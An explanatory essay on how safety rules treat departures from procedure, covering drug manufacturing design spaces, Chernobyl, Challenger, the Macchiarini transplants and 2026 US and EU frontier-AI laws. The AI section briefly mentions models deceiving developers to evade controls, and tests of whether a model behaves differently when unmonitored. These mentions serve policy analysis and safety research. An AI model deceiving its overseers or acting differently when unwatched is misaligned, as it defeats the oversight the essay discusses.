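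The staff report also explains how quality limits can discourage measurement. Suppose every tablet in a tested sample must contain between 75 and 125 per cent of the intended dose, and one tablet in a thousand falls outside that range. A company that tests 10 tablets has a 1 per cent chance of finding a bad one. If it tests 1,000 to understand the variation, the chance rises to 63 per cent. A bad result leads to an investigation and perhaps a rejected batch, so a company that learns less about its product is less likely to face sanctions.

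Regulators have good reason to worry about small changes, though. In 1998 Johnson & Johnson changed the stabiliser in Eprex, an anaemia drug sold outside the United States. In the following years, an unusual number of patients developed antibodies that stopped them from making red blood cells. Scientists dispute the exact cause, but many suspect the new formulation. European regulators had wanted the change because the old stabiliser came from human blood, so this also shows that an authorised improvement can do unexpected harm.

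### An approved range in place of a fixed setting

The FDA's initiative contributed to an international guideline, ICH Q8. (ICH is a body through which regulators and drug companies agree on common standards.) The guideline introduced the "design space", a set of combinations of materials and settings that a company has shown will produce a good product. According to *Investigating the Food and Drug Administration Biotherapeutics Review and Approval Process*, the FDA accepts changes within the space, but the company needs approval to move outside it.

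In a hypothetical example, a company dries tablet granules for three hours at 55 °C. Its experiments show that two hours at 60 °C and four hours at 50 °C work equally well, but that four hours at 60 °C makes the granules too dry. Separate limits on time and temperature, of two to four hours and 50 to 60 °C, would wrongly permit the last combination. A design space can exclude it and still let the company choose among the others.

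This arrangement rewards research, since a company gains freedom by running experiments and showing the regulator the results. It helps less with new ideas, because replacing a dryer with a different technology, for example, would probably take the company outside the approved space.

Few companies have used the design space. The best figures come from Europe. In *Implementation of Quality by Design (QbD) Principles in Regulatory Dossiers*, ter Horst, Turimella and colleagues (2021) searched the public assessment reports of all 494 medicines approved there from 2014 to 2019. They found that 151 (31 per cent) used quality by design, the wider approach that includes the design space. Among the 271 medicines with full applications, the share was 38 per cent and did not grow over the period.

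A design space is optional even within quality by design. The share of quality-by-design products that claimed one rose from 6 per cent in 2016 (apparently one product) to 35 per cent in 2018 (apparently seven). The EU approved 54 full applications in 2018. In Japan, according to figures that ter Horst and colleagues cite, design spaces averaged 2 per cent from 2009 to 2018 and did not become more common.

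The method could miss companies whose assessment reports didn't mention the approach, but a later study of 1,780 European products approved from 2009 to 2023 reached a similar conclusion. It found that a "relatively low number" had adopted quality by design or described elements of it, according to European Pharmaceutical Review's *Driving Quality by Design as a quality standard in drug development*. American figures are harder to get because the FDA does not track these applications, the trade publication Pink Sheet reported.

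Cost is one likely reason for the low uptake. In a 2012 survey, more than half of the respondents from industry did not agree that quality by design gave a better return on investment. In the European study, small firms used it for 13 per cent of their products (4 of 31), compared with 32 per cent for larger companies. Uncertainty also plays a part. Pink Sheet described manufacturers as frustrated because regulators had not made clear what relief they would get in return. At a 2014 workshop covered by PharmTech, an FDA official listed verifying design spaces among the main concerns. A company may map its range on small equipment and then have to show that the range also holds in a full-sized factory.

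In 2019 ICH adopted another guideline, Q12, which lets a company and a regulator agree in advance which parts of a process are binding. The company can then change the rest under its own quality system. They can also agree on a protocol for a future change, setting out the tests the company will run and the results it must achieve. If the change passes, the company can introduce it with a lighter review. Such a protocol suits an experiment with a new method better than a design space does, because the regulator approves the tests before anyone knows the results.

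### The devices compared

| Device | Who decides | What it permits | What people must report | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency power | The pilot, or a senior operator at a nuclear plant | Breaking a rule as far as the emergency requires | Pilots: a written report if the FAA asks. Plants: notice to the NRC within an hour | Mostly reasoning |
| Immunity for reporting | The FAA, under fixed conditions | Nothing in advance; it waives penalties for inadvertent violations | The incident, to NASA, within ten days | Many reports; effect on accidents unclear |
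| Experimental status | The FAA, before the first flight | Planned tests within set limits | The purpose, number and location of flights, in advance | Equipment can be tried before certification; amateur-built aircraft have more than their share of fatal accidents |
| Screened self-approval | The plant, unless the plan meets one of eight criteria | Changes and tests with at most a minimal effect on risk | A summary to the NRC at least every 24 months | Plants have tested useful methods; no figures on safety |
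| Approved range | The regulator sets the range, and the company moves within it | Any combination inside the range | Supporting data in the application | Few companies claim one |

If laboratories had all five devices, the researcher with the vapour could use experimental status or screened self-approval. Under experimental status, she would describe her test to the regulator and run it where a failure could not affect anyone else. Under self-approval, she could isolate a few test pieces, write down why the test posed no new danger and begin the same week. An approved range would help her only later, once she had enough data to show which combinations of vapour and time killed the spores. If she ran the test without any of these permissions, and there was no emergency, she would face a penalty even if the vapour worked.

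## Should experts decide for themselves when to depart?

A pilot with smoke in the cockpit decides alone whether to break a flight rule, and the operators of an American nuclear plant judge for themselves whether a planned test needs approval. Specialists may understand their hazards best, which would be a reason to give more of them this freedom. The argument against doing so is that disasters have happened when skilled people relied on their own judgement, in one case while running a safety test.

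### A safety test at Chernobyl

A reactor's pumps must keep water circulating even if the plant loses its electricity supply. At Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, diesel generators would take over, but they needed time to start. The designers meant to fill the gap with power from the turbine, which keeps spinning for a while after its steam is cut off. Unit 4 entered service in December 1983 before anyone had tested this method on it. In a 1982 test on Unit 3, the turbine did not supply suitable current for long enough, and engineers tried again with improved equipment in 1984 and 1985. The test of 26 April 1986 was therefore planned safety research, like the vapour experiment.

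Advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) wrote two reports on the Chernobyl accident, INSAG-1 and INSAG-7. According to INSAG-1, the *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), electrical rather than nuclear experts initiated the test and wrote its procedures. They presumed that the test could not affect the reactor's safety, and the station's staff let it proceed without the required formal approval from their own safety group.

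The plan called for a reactor power of at least 700 megawatts. As staff reduced the power that night, it fell to about 30 megawatts, and they could raise it only to 200. To reach 200, they had to pull most of the control rods, which absorb neutrons and slow the reaction, out of the core. The operating rules required them to shut down the reactor once the equivalent of 15 or fewer rods remained in the core, and a calculation after the accident put the number at 8.

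The staff began the test anyway, and 36 seconds later an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button. As the control rods returned, the graphite sections at their lower ends pushed neutron-absorbing water out of the bottom of the core, which increased the reaction there. This probably contributed decisively to the surge of power that destroyed the reactor. Thirty-one plant workers and emergency responders died, and the authorities evacuated 135,000 people.

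In 1986 the IAEA's advisers concluded that the root cause of the Chernobyl accident was the "human element". They relied on Soviet experts, who had not told them about the flaw in the control rods. Their second report, *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), shifted the emphasis to the reactor's design and withdrew several of the accusations against the staff.

| What the staff did | The advisers' view in 1986 | The advisers' view in 1992 |
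|---|---|---|
| Ran the reactor below 700 megawatts | Normal procedures forbade it | No rule forbade it, though one should have |
| Disconnected the emergency cooling system | A violation | Allowed with the chief engineer's permission, which they had; no effect on the accident |
| Disabled the automatic shutdown that follows the loss of both turbines | A crucial violation, because the shutdown would have saved the reactor | Normal procedures required it at low power; the shutdown might itself have destroyed the reactor |
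| Withdrew too many control rods | A violation | A violation, and more dangerous than the advisers had realised |

The second report criticizes the designers. Tests at another plant had revealed the flaw in the rods in 1983. The chief design engineer informed the other plants and promised design changes, but did not make them. The operating procedures described the 15-rod limit as a way to keep power evenly spread through the core, and did not explain that the emergency shutdown depended on it.

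The advisers still called the staff's last-minute changes to the test the most reprehensible part of their conduct. When the reactor would not reach the planned power, the staff should have stopped and had someone evaluate a new plan. Instead they ran the test in a state that nobody had analysed. This is strong evidence against letting experimenters revise a dangerous test as they go. A Soviet commission, whose findings the IAEA printed with the second report, thought the accident might not have happened if the test had been run at 700 megawatts, although nobody had done the calculations to confirm this.

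But strictly following the procedures would not have made the reactor safe. The commission described how an automatic reduction in power, which the procedures permitted, could leave the reactor with fewer than 15 rods within about an hour. The rules then required a shutdown, but attempting one could have caused the same explosion. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer on duty that night, also disputed some of the advisers' physics, though he had an obvious interest in clearing his name. In Nuclear Engineering International, he rejected many people's assumption that the high flow of water had made boiling begin at the bottom of the core.

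Breaching safety rules at explosion-prone plants was already a crime under the Ukrainian criminal code, and the Los Angeles Times' *6 Go on Trial in Chernobyl Disaster* reported that prosecutors charged five of the six defendants under that article. The Los Angeles Times' *6 Guilty in Chernobyl Blast, Sentenced to Labor Camps* reported that the plant's director, its chief engineer and Dyatlov received the maximum sentence of ten years. One of the other three convicted was the reactor's atomic energy inspector.

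The threat probably failed for several reasons. The article applied when a breach led to deaths or other grave consequences, so staff who expected no harm had little reason to expect punishment. The authorities did not enforce many of their safety rules. The day before the accident, staff ran the reactor at or below the 15-rod limit for more than six hours, apparently on purpose, and nothing happened. They also did not know why the limit mattered. A heavier sentence would not have changed any of this, but a reviewer who knew about the rods might have stopped the test.

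### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven crew members. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in a booster rocket, where rubber seals called O-rings should have contained it. Engineers had seen damage to these seals on earlier flights. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan examined why they kept approving launches.

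Vaughan first suspected that managers had broken the rules to keep to their schedule. But when she studied the three most controversial decisions in depth, she found that each complied with NASA's rules, as Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* recounts. Managers had used a formal procedure to waive requirements, which had looked to outsiders like reckless disregard of them.

Vaughan called the process behind these decisions the "normalization of deviance". After each flight, engineers looked for what had gone wrong and tried to fix it, for example by adding heat-resistant putty to protect the seals. The shuttle kept returning, and NASA came to regard damage to the seals as an acceptable risk, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. In *System Effects*, Vaughan adds that almost every mission produced anomalies in many parts, so the seal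 damage did not stand out as a warning.

A run of successes can be weak evidence of safety. Suppose a flaw destroys one flight in 25 on average. The chance that 24 flights in a row will return safely is 0.96^24, or about 38 per cent. Challenger was lost on the shuttle programme's 25th flight. An engineer who took the first 24 flights as proof that the seals were good enough would have been relying on a result that luck could easily produce.

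The decisions that Vaughan studied broke none of NASA's rules, so no penalty for breaking rules could have deterred them. The weakness was in the exceptions, because the people who granted a waiver for one flight also judged the damage on the next, and each safe return made a little more damage seem normal. A nuclear plant runs a similar risk if it uses up its safety margin through a series of "minimal" changes.

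Opponents of expert discretion can't easily use Challenger as an example, because some of the experts wanted to delay the launch. Engineers warned about the cold weather but did not have enough data to persuade NASA's managers that flying was unsafe. If those engineers had been free to decide, the crew might have lived. The managers should have required evidence that a launch in such cold was safe, since the engineers could not be expected to prove in advance that it would fail.

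NASA also had trouble learning from the Challenger accident. After the shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, investigators traced both losses partly to the same pattern. In Columbia's case, engineers had grown used to foam breaking off and hitting the shuttle.

### Macchiarini's windpipe transplants

Paolo Macchiarini, an Italian surgeon, had much more personal freedom than NASA's engineers. In 2011 and 2012 he replaced the windpipes of three patients at Karolinska University Hospital in Sweden with synthetic ones. He won praise in 2011 for what he claimed was the first operation of its kind, but all three patients later died.

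At his trial, Macchiarini insisted that he had chosen the transplants after ruling out every other option, according to The Journal's *Swedish surgeon jailed for performing unnecessary windpipe procedures on patients* (2023). In June 2022 a district court cleared him of two charges of assault and gave him a suspended sentence on the third. A year later the Svea Court of Appeal (2023) convicted him of gross assault in all three cases and sentenced him to two and a half years in prison.

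Both courts found that the operations lacked a basis in science and proven experience. The district court thought the first two patients had been in an emergency, but the appeal court disagreed. The appeal court accepted that the third patient's case was an emergency but still called the operation indefensible. It did not doubt that Macchiarini had hoped his method would work, but convicted him because he knew that the patients could be injured and suffer, and was indifferent to that risk.

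Macchiarini was therefore subject to at least one rule that carried a penalty, the law of assault. Swedish law also required approval from an ethics board for research on people, and he had not obtained it for these operations. The chief prosecutor in the case says in the Swedish Prosecution Authority's *Comment from the Prosecutor Concerning Verdict in Case with Artificial Tracheas* (2023) that a wide range of circumstances clearly showed that the operations were research, not care.

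That distinction probably explains much of why he was not deterred. A surgeon who describes an untested operation as a last attempt to save a patient can avoid the board that would review it as an experiment. Punishment under the law of assault was also a distant threat. Even with more than a decade of hindsight, two courts disagreed about which patients were in an emergency, while praise for the first operation arrived within months. The prison sentence came far too late to protect the second and third patients. A hospital rule requiring independent surgeons to confirm that a patient had no better option might have protected them.

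The judgment should not frighten every doctor who tries something new. It would be hard to call a researcher indifferent if she tests an implant in animals first, tells patients what she doesn't know and stops after a bad result. The researcher with the vapour would be in an even stronger position, because she can test her idea without putting anything in anyone's body.

### Limits on workers, or knowledge that workers revise

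The Chernobyl and Macchiarini cases suggest that specialists need firm limits, but nobody had explained to the Chernobyl staff why one of their rules existed. Safety researchers have long disagreed about which of these problems matters more. *Working to rule, or working safely?* (Hale and Borys, 2013) reviews the research on workplace safety rules since 1986 and describes two opposing views.

In one view, rules are fixed, comprehensive limits that people higher up impose on what workers may do, and managers should suppress violations. In another, workers are experts who develop rules from local experience, and doing the job well depends largely on adapting rules to circumstances that their writers did not foresee.

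Accident investigations provide much of the evidence for the first view. The sociologist Mascini mentions a 1999 radiation accident that caused 49 casualties at a nuclear plant in Tokai, Japan. The official rule was to move uranium through pipes, but workers poured it into a tank from a bucket. In 2000, an explosion killed 22 people in the Dutch city of Enschede, and the main causes identified were illegal storage containers and illegal trade in fireworks.

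Such investigations can make departures look more dangerous than they are. Suppose workers break a rule on nine days out of ten and breaking it does no harm. Investigators will still find that the rule was broken on the day of about nine accidents in ten. To learn whether the rule prevents accidents, they would also need to know how often people broke it on days when nothing went wrong, and accident reports rarely include this. In a case like Tokai, the physics can establish that breaking the rule was dangerous without such a comparison, but the effects of breaking most workplace rules are less clear-cut.

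Much of the evidence for the second view comes from observing people at work. In *Catching them at it*, Iszatt-White (2007) studied road maintenance workers and found that even "best practice" could not eliminate or control some major risks, so workers who followed the rules were still exposed to them. Evans and Silbey observed laboratory scientists who had developed skilled habits where no detailed rule existed. But Iszatt-White also describes risks that people underestimated even though the possible outcomes were known, so workers can be right that a rule is inadequate and still misjudge the danger of ignoring it.

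In the second part of *Working to rule or working safely?* (2013), Hale and Borys propose a way of managing rules that draws on both views. Organisations would continually monitor how people use a rule and adapt it when it does not fit the work. When someone needed an exception, managers would learn something about the rule as well as about that person.

In the steriliser example, a technician might report that steam penetrates narrow tubing badly. The laboratory would check how often it handles such tubing and whether spores survive in it. If they do, the laboratory would test the vapour on a few contaminated pieces, write a separate rule for tubing, train the staff and keep checking the results. The technician would not have to choose between obeying a bad rule and breaking it alone, and her colleagues would benefit from what she noticed.

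The method depends on people admitting when a rule doesn't work. Managers would therefore have to treat people who report a difficulty differently from people who hide a shortcut, much as the FAA does with people who file reports with NASA.

Challenger shows how such a system can go wrong. NASA's engineers also recorded each anomaly, studied it and adjusted what they considered acceptable. An organisation that adapts its rules needs a limit that stays fixed even after a run of good luck, such as a level of damage that always stops the next launch until someone outside the project has reviewed the damage. Hale and Borys call for more research on how people use rules in practice, so their proposal is reasonable but still needs testing.

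### Who should judge a departure?

The person who knows most about an experiment often also has the most to gain from going ahead, so letting experts decide for themselves when to depart from procedure can be risky. Macchiarini stood to gain fame from his transplants. The IAEA advisers found that regulators had been too weak to counter the pressure to produce electricity at Chernobyl. Critics of penalties argue that rule-makers without expertise cannot tell useful departures from reckless ones, which might be a reason to leave the decision to specialists.

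Outsiders also have a claim to be heard because they may be harmed. The people evacuated from around Chernobyl had no say in the test, and tests of AI models have since harmed outside organisations. An experimenter may take outsiders' interests seriously and still give those interests less weight than the outsiders would.

Experts can also be overconfident. The staff at Chernobyl apparently believed that the reactor was safe as long as the equivalent of 15 rods remained in the core, wherever they were. But their positions mattered a great deal, because a rod near the edge of the core does little to slow the reaction when it first moves. The staff had hardly ever run the reactor in such a state, so they had not learned this from experience.

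Outside rule-makers have their own weaknesses. They may misunderstand the hazard, as the French authorities at first did with fragments of anthrax DNA, and they tend to revise rules slowly, as OSHA did with power presses.

Rules written by specialists can still have these problems. Specialists helped write Medicare's sepsis measure, which still lagged behind the clinical trials. The American pathogen policy of July 2026 requires expert reviewers but could delay a better safeguard. Chernobyl's designers understood the reactor better than anyone else, yet they left the operators with misleading procedures.

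The premise about expertise therefore seems partly right, since someone who cannot recognise a dangerous experiment will judge experiments poorly. But lack of expertise explains only some bad rules. Letting the experimenter decide solves that problem but gives the decision to someone with a stake in the result. A reviewer can have the expertise without the stake, and the IAEA advisers recommended this combination when they called independent technical review a cornerstone of safety.

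An example with invented numbers shows when such a review is worth having. Suppose specialists in a field think of 100 departures. Eighty are useful, like the harmless vapour test, and are worth 58 each to society. The other 20 are reckless and cause an average loss of D each. Without review, the specialists recognise and drop eight of the reckless ones. An independent specialist would stop 18 of the 20 but would also wrongly reject eight useful tests, and each review costs 3.

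| Who decides | Tests that go ahead | Value to society |
|---|---|---|
| The specialists themselves | 80 useful, 12 reckless | 4,640 − 12D |
| An independent specialist | 72 useful, 2 reckless | 3,876 − 2D |
| A reviewer who can't tell them apart and approves everything | 80 useful, 20 reckless | 4,340 − 20D |
| Nobody, because the rule forbids all departures | None | 0 |

If D is below about 76, society does best by letting the specialists decide. Between 76 and 1,938, the independent specialist gives the best result, even after accounting for the burden of the reviews and the useful tests lost. Above 1,938, a complete ban is best, because even two reckless tests would do too much damage. The reviewer who can't tell the tests apart is never the best choice, as critics of non-specialist regulators would expect.

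These boundaries depend on the numbers used. If a review cost 30 instead of 3, the specialists should decide for themselves whenever D is below about 346. Slow permission therefore strengthens the case for discretion, but only for departures that can do limited harm. That includes the vapour test if the researcher steams every piece afterwards, but not running a reactor in an unstable state, even if its operators are confident.

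In practice, a regulator would have to estimate D before knowing which tests were reckless. Even a non-specialist could often do this by asking how far the harm could spread, much as the FAA does with optional safety equipment for small aircraft.

No study appears to have compared safety rules that carried the same penalties but were written by people with different levels of expertise. New York's sepsis rules and Medicare's allow only a rough comparison, because they also differed in their penalties and starting dates.

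Researchers could test the premise more directly by collecting old proposals for departures, removing any information about how they turned out, and asking reviewers to pick out the dangerous ones. The reviewers would include specialists in the same field, general safety inspectors, and specialists from neighbouring fields. The last group matters because the electrical engineers who planned the Chernobyl test were experts, but not in how the reactor behaved.

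## Which AI rules now penalise departures from a safety procedure?

The American states that regulate the most powerful AI models, California, New York and Illinois, require each large developer to write, publish and follow its own safety procedures. They can fine a developer that departs from those procedures, but they do not prescribe how to test the models. In December 2026 only California's requirement was in force. The European Union has broader duties and much larger fines.

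### What the state laws punish

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers "frontier models", general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), these developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage.

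The framework must cover ten topics, such as how the developer decides whether a model is dangerous, how it uses outside testers and how it stops thieves from copying an unreleased model. But California's law does not require every developer to run a particular test, set a maximum level of risk or give any agency the job of approving frameworks. No official has a clear power to reject a framework that covers all ten topics badly, whereas inspectors can find a meat processor's plan inadequate.

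The penalty clause, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, allows a fine of up to $1 million per violation. A developer can be fined for failing to publish a required document, making a misleading statement, failing to report an incident, or failing "to comply with its own frontier AI framework". Only the state's attorney general can sue. The fine falls on the company, so an engineer who departs from the framework is more likely to be penalised by her employer than by the state.

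Lawmakers softened the bill before passing it. They cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and added an exception for statements made reasonably and in good faith, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. They also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, partly to address opponents' concerns, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

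New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a heavily amended version in March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the amended version as closely tracking California's law. The amendment cut the maximum fines to a tenth, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

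The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* differs from California's law in two ways that matter for experimenters. It exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities, and it requires developers to describe their procedures "in detail", whereas California requires them to describe only how they "approach" each topic.

Illinois went further in July 2026, becoming the first state to require a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three statutes as one regulatory template with local additions. The Senate-passed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* starts the framework and audit duties in January 2028. The auditor must have worked with specialists in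 frontier model safety. The audit report must describe any material deviation, explain the reason for it and recommend improvements.

This gives the developer a chance to explain a useful deviation to someone who might understand it. However, the developer must also send a redacted copy of the report to the attorney general, who can sue over the same deviation. A developer that wants to avoid a lawsuit therefore has some reason to keep its auditor's list of deviations short. Pilots who report their mistakes to NASA have better protection, because the aviation regulator generally can't use their reports against them.

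All three laws leave room for some safety research through their definitions. A developer that gives outsiders access to a model mainly for evaluation has not "deployed" it, so it doesn't yet have to publish a report on it. If a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, that can be a reportable incident, but not if it happens in a test designed to bring out such behaviour. Without that exception, every experiment that succeeded in bringing out deception would lead to an incident report.

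### Europe's larger fines

The EU's AI Act (2024) imposes extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations falls into this category. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate these models with standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties have applied since August 2025. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers for intentional or negligent breaches, up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

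The duty to use standardised protocols is prescriptive, but because the protocols must reflect "the state of the art", the required protocol can change without an amendment to the law. The Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which companies sign voluntarily, supplies much of the detail. Signatories write a safety and security framework, give the Commission's AI Office access to it, follow it and keep it up to date. A provider may use another approach but must show the Commission that it is adequate.

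The Code's recitals acknowledge that the best safety methods are still evolving, and state that a provider able to show equal or better safety by more efficient means deserves recognition for advancing the field. This is unusually direct encouragement to experiment, but it is not a safe harbour, because a recital does not promise that the Commission will forgive a provider whose new method turns out worse.

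### Promises and bills in Washington

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with the White House. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though President Trump called it "morally binding".

Congress had passed no comparable law by early December. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes states acting without comprehensive federal legislation. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the main federal attempts to override state laws were an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which was a statute.

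The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require audits and incident reports. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development or internal use if either presented an imminent catastrophic risk (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). As introduced, the bill would have barred states from imposing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. In November one of its two authors, Lori Trahan, published an outline that would preserve stricter state laws. The full text was not yet out (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

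Another proposal would resemble the select agent laws much more closely. Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans a bill with criminal penalties for employees of AI companies who deploy unauthorised systems or disable technical safeguards. Safety researchers sometimes disable safeguards to find out what a model could do if an attacker got past them. Unless the bill exempts such tests, it could expose researchers to prosecution for ordinary safety research.

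The table lists the rules that a developer had to deal with, or had promised to follow, in December 2026.

| Rule | When it applies | Grounds for a fine | Maximum fine | Main design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Breach of the developer's own framework; missing or misleading documents; unreported incidents | $1 million per violation | Management-based |
| New York, RAISE Act | From January 2027 | The same | $1 million, then $3 million | Management-based |
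| Illinois, SB 315 | Framework and audits from January 2028 | The same, and failure to get an audit | $1 million, then $3 million | Management-based |
| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Intentional or negligent breach of the Act's duties | 3% of turnover or €15 million | Mixed |
| EU Code of Practice | For companies that sign | None of its own; it helps show compliance with the Act | None | Mostly management-based |
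| White House accord | Since September 2026 | None | None | Management-based |

The state laws also contain prescriptive parts, mostly about paperwork. For example, developers must report critical incidents to California within 15 days and to New York within 72 hours. The main duties in these laws are not performance-based, so a developer that follows a weak framework does not breach the framework clause even if its model causes a disaster. The victims could still sue under other laws.

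### What happens when a developer finds a better test?

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to give every new model a biology exam, Test A, and to delay release if the model scores above 60 per cent. An engineer there discovers that Test A misses models that answer exam questions badly but give good practical help in a laboratory, so she designs Test B, which catches them. Under California's law, the developer's position depends on how it introduces Test B.

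| What the developer does | Does it breach its framework? |
|---|---|
| Runs Test B alongside Test A | No |
| Changes the framework to require Test B, then uses it | Apparently not, if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days |
| Uses Test B alone and leaves the framework as it was | Yes, even if Test B is better |
| Had promised only to use "appropriate tests" | Probably not |

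The first two options make this law much less restrictive for experimenters than most rules in older fields. The engineer can try Test B today without a variance or a review board. If it works, the developer can adopt it without asking any official, whereas American pathogen researchers need their funding agency to approve a change to a safeguard. Because the developer must publish a justification, other developers also learn about the flaw in Test A.

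The third option is a breach because the clause penalises failure to follow the framework, whatever the result. California's good-faith exception would not help, since it covers only what a developer says about its compliance. The developer could honestly admit that it had dropped Test A and still owe a fine. A fine seems fair for skipping a simple step, because a developer that could abandon any test by claiming to have a better one would not be bound by its framework.

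Some experiments require the developer to depart from a safeguard, not just add a test. Suppose a developer promises in its framework that software will monitor every model at all times, and a researcher wants to know whether a model behaves differently when it is unmonitored. She can't find out without breaking the promise. But because the developer wrote the framework, it can add an exception, perhaps for experiments that run on an isolated computer and have approval from a colleague outside the project. Nuclear plants do something similar when they screen their own tests.

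The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had breached its own framework, and therefore California's law, when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 without certain safeguards. Fortune reported that OpenAI disputed this and said the framework's wording was ambiguous. A developer that has been through such a dispute will probably write its next framework more carefully, which could mean stating its commitments more clearly or promising less.

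### The incentive to promise less

The last row of the Test A table shows that fining developers for breaking their own promises works poorly when the promises are vague, because vague promises are almost impossible to break. Suppose a developer makes 50 specific promises, each with a 4 per cent chance of being breached in a given year, and a quarter of breaches lead to the full California fine of $1 million. The developer can expect to pay 50 × 0.04 × 0.25 × $1 million, or $500,000 a year. If it replaces half of the promises with general statements that are very hard to breach, it saves about $250,000 a year.

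This gives developers a real but weak incentive to keep their frameworks vague. The law applies only to developers with revenue above $500 million, so avoiding a fine saves them at most 0.05 per cent of revenue. Bad publicity from a lawsuit could cost much more, but so could the reaction of customers and employees to an empty framework. It is also unclear what counts as one violation. If the attorney general counted each affected model or each day as a violation, the fines could grow quickly, and developers would have a stronger reason to be vague.

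The other way to avoid a breach is to revise the framework often. California requires a justification for each material change but doesn't say how good the justification must be. In the Test A example, the developer could raise the highest score it allows from 60 to 70 per cent just before releasing a model that scores 65, and explain that it now considers 70 safe enough. Readers of the new framework couldn't tell whether the developer had learnt something about biology or wanted to release the model on time.

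Developers had revised and sometimes loosened their frameworks before any of these fines existed. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause saying it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed a security standard so that it no longer had to protect against some insiders, shortly before first applying the standard to a model. California's governor signed SB 53 that September. Developers therefore have reasons other than fines to promise less, and a looser framework alone is not evidence that penalties are working badly.

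The most discussed change came on 24 February 2026, after the California law took effect, when Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with a third version that dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Semafor reported the change as an attempt to avoid slowing development, and no evidence has emerged that the law's fine played a part, though the timing fits the theory that fines discourage firm promises.

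Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for the California law in December 2025 and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. Keeping two documents lets a developer set ambitious goals in one and limit its legal exposure in the other. This may not fully protect the developer, because California defines a framework by its contents (written protocols for managing catastrophic risk) rather than its title, so a court could decide that the voluntary policy counts too.

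Researchers could test whether the fines affect companies' safety frameworks by counting the checkable promises in each framework before and after January 2026. Companies just below the $500 million threshold would make a useful comparison, because they face the same competition but not the same penalty. The sample would be small because few companies train frontier models, and the comparison would be weaker if those below the threshold expect to cross it soon.

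### Fixed rules for a young field

In *From Principles to Rules* (2024), Jonas Schuett, Markus Anderljung and colleagues discussed how specific AI safety law should be. A principle might require developers to make sure their models are safe, while a rule might require them to test for dangerous capabilities using a particular protocol. Rules are easier to follow and enforce, but nobody knew which protocols worked best, and a rule written in 2024 could soon have been out of date. Schuett and colleagues recommended starting with principles, having regulators watch closely how developers applied them, and urgently building up the regulators' expertise. More rules could be added as good practice emerged.

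Their proposal depends heavily on close oversight by regulators. If Calfee and Craswell's theory is right, a principle without that oversight could produce less safety than an imperfect rule.

The states have so far neither imposed a general duty to make models safe nor prescribed tests. Cary Coglianese, who helped define management-based regulation in 2003, defended a similar approach with Colton Crum in *Leashes, Not Guardrails* (2025). They argue that AI is too varied and changes too fast for fixed rules, so the law should make companies manage their own risks. They also accept that someone has to oversee the companies. Illinois's auditors could provide some of that oversight, but California has no equivalent.

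The debate about federal law raises the same problem of settling rules too early. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, criticised a proposed three-year ban on some state AI laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI", Keith reports. He wants states to try different approaches so that Congress can learn from them. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, answered that inconsistent requirements are costly, especially for small companies. His point about small companies applies less to the frontier laws, because their framework duties cover only companies with large revenues.

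OpenAI proposed a more demanding approach in September 2026, when it called for safety cases before frontier training runs continue. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Its author can choose the evidence, so the engineer with Test B could use her results immediately. It also puts the burden of proof on those who want to proceed, which NASA's managers failed to do before the Challenger launch.

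Developers may also struggle to meet the burden of proof, because a training run of unprecedented size has no safety record, like an untried safety method under OSHA's experimental variances. They might meet the burden in stages, using evidence from a small run to support a larger one.

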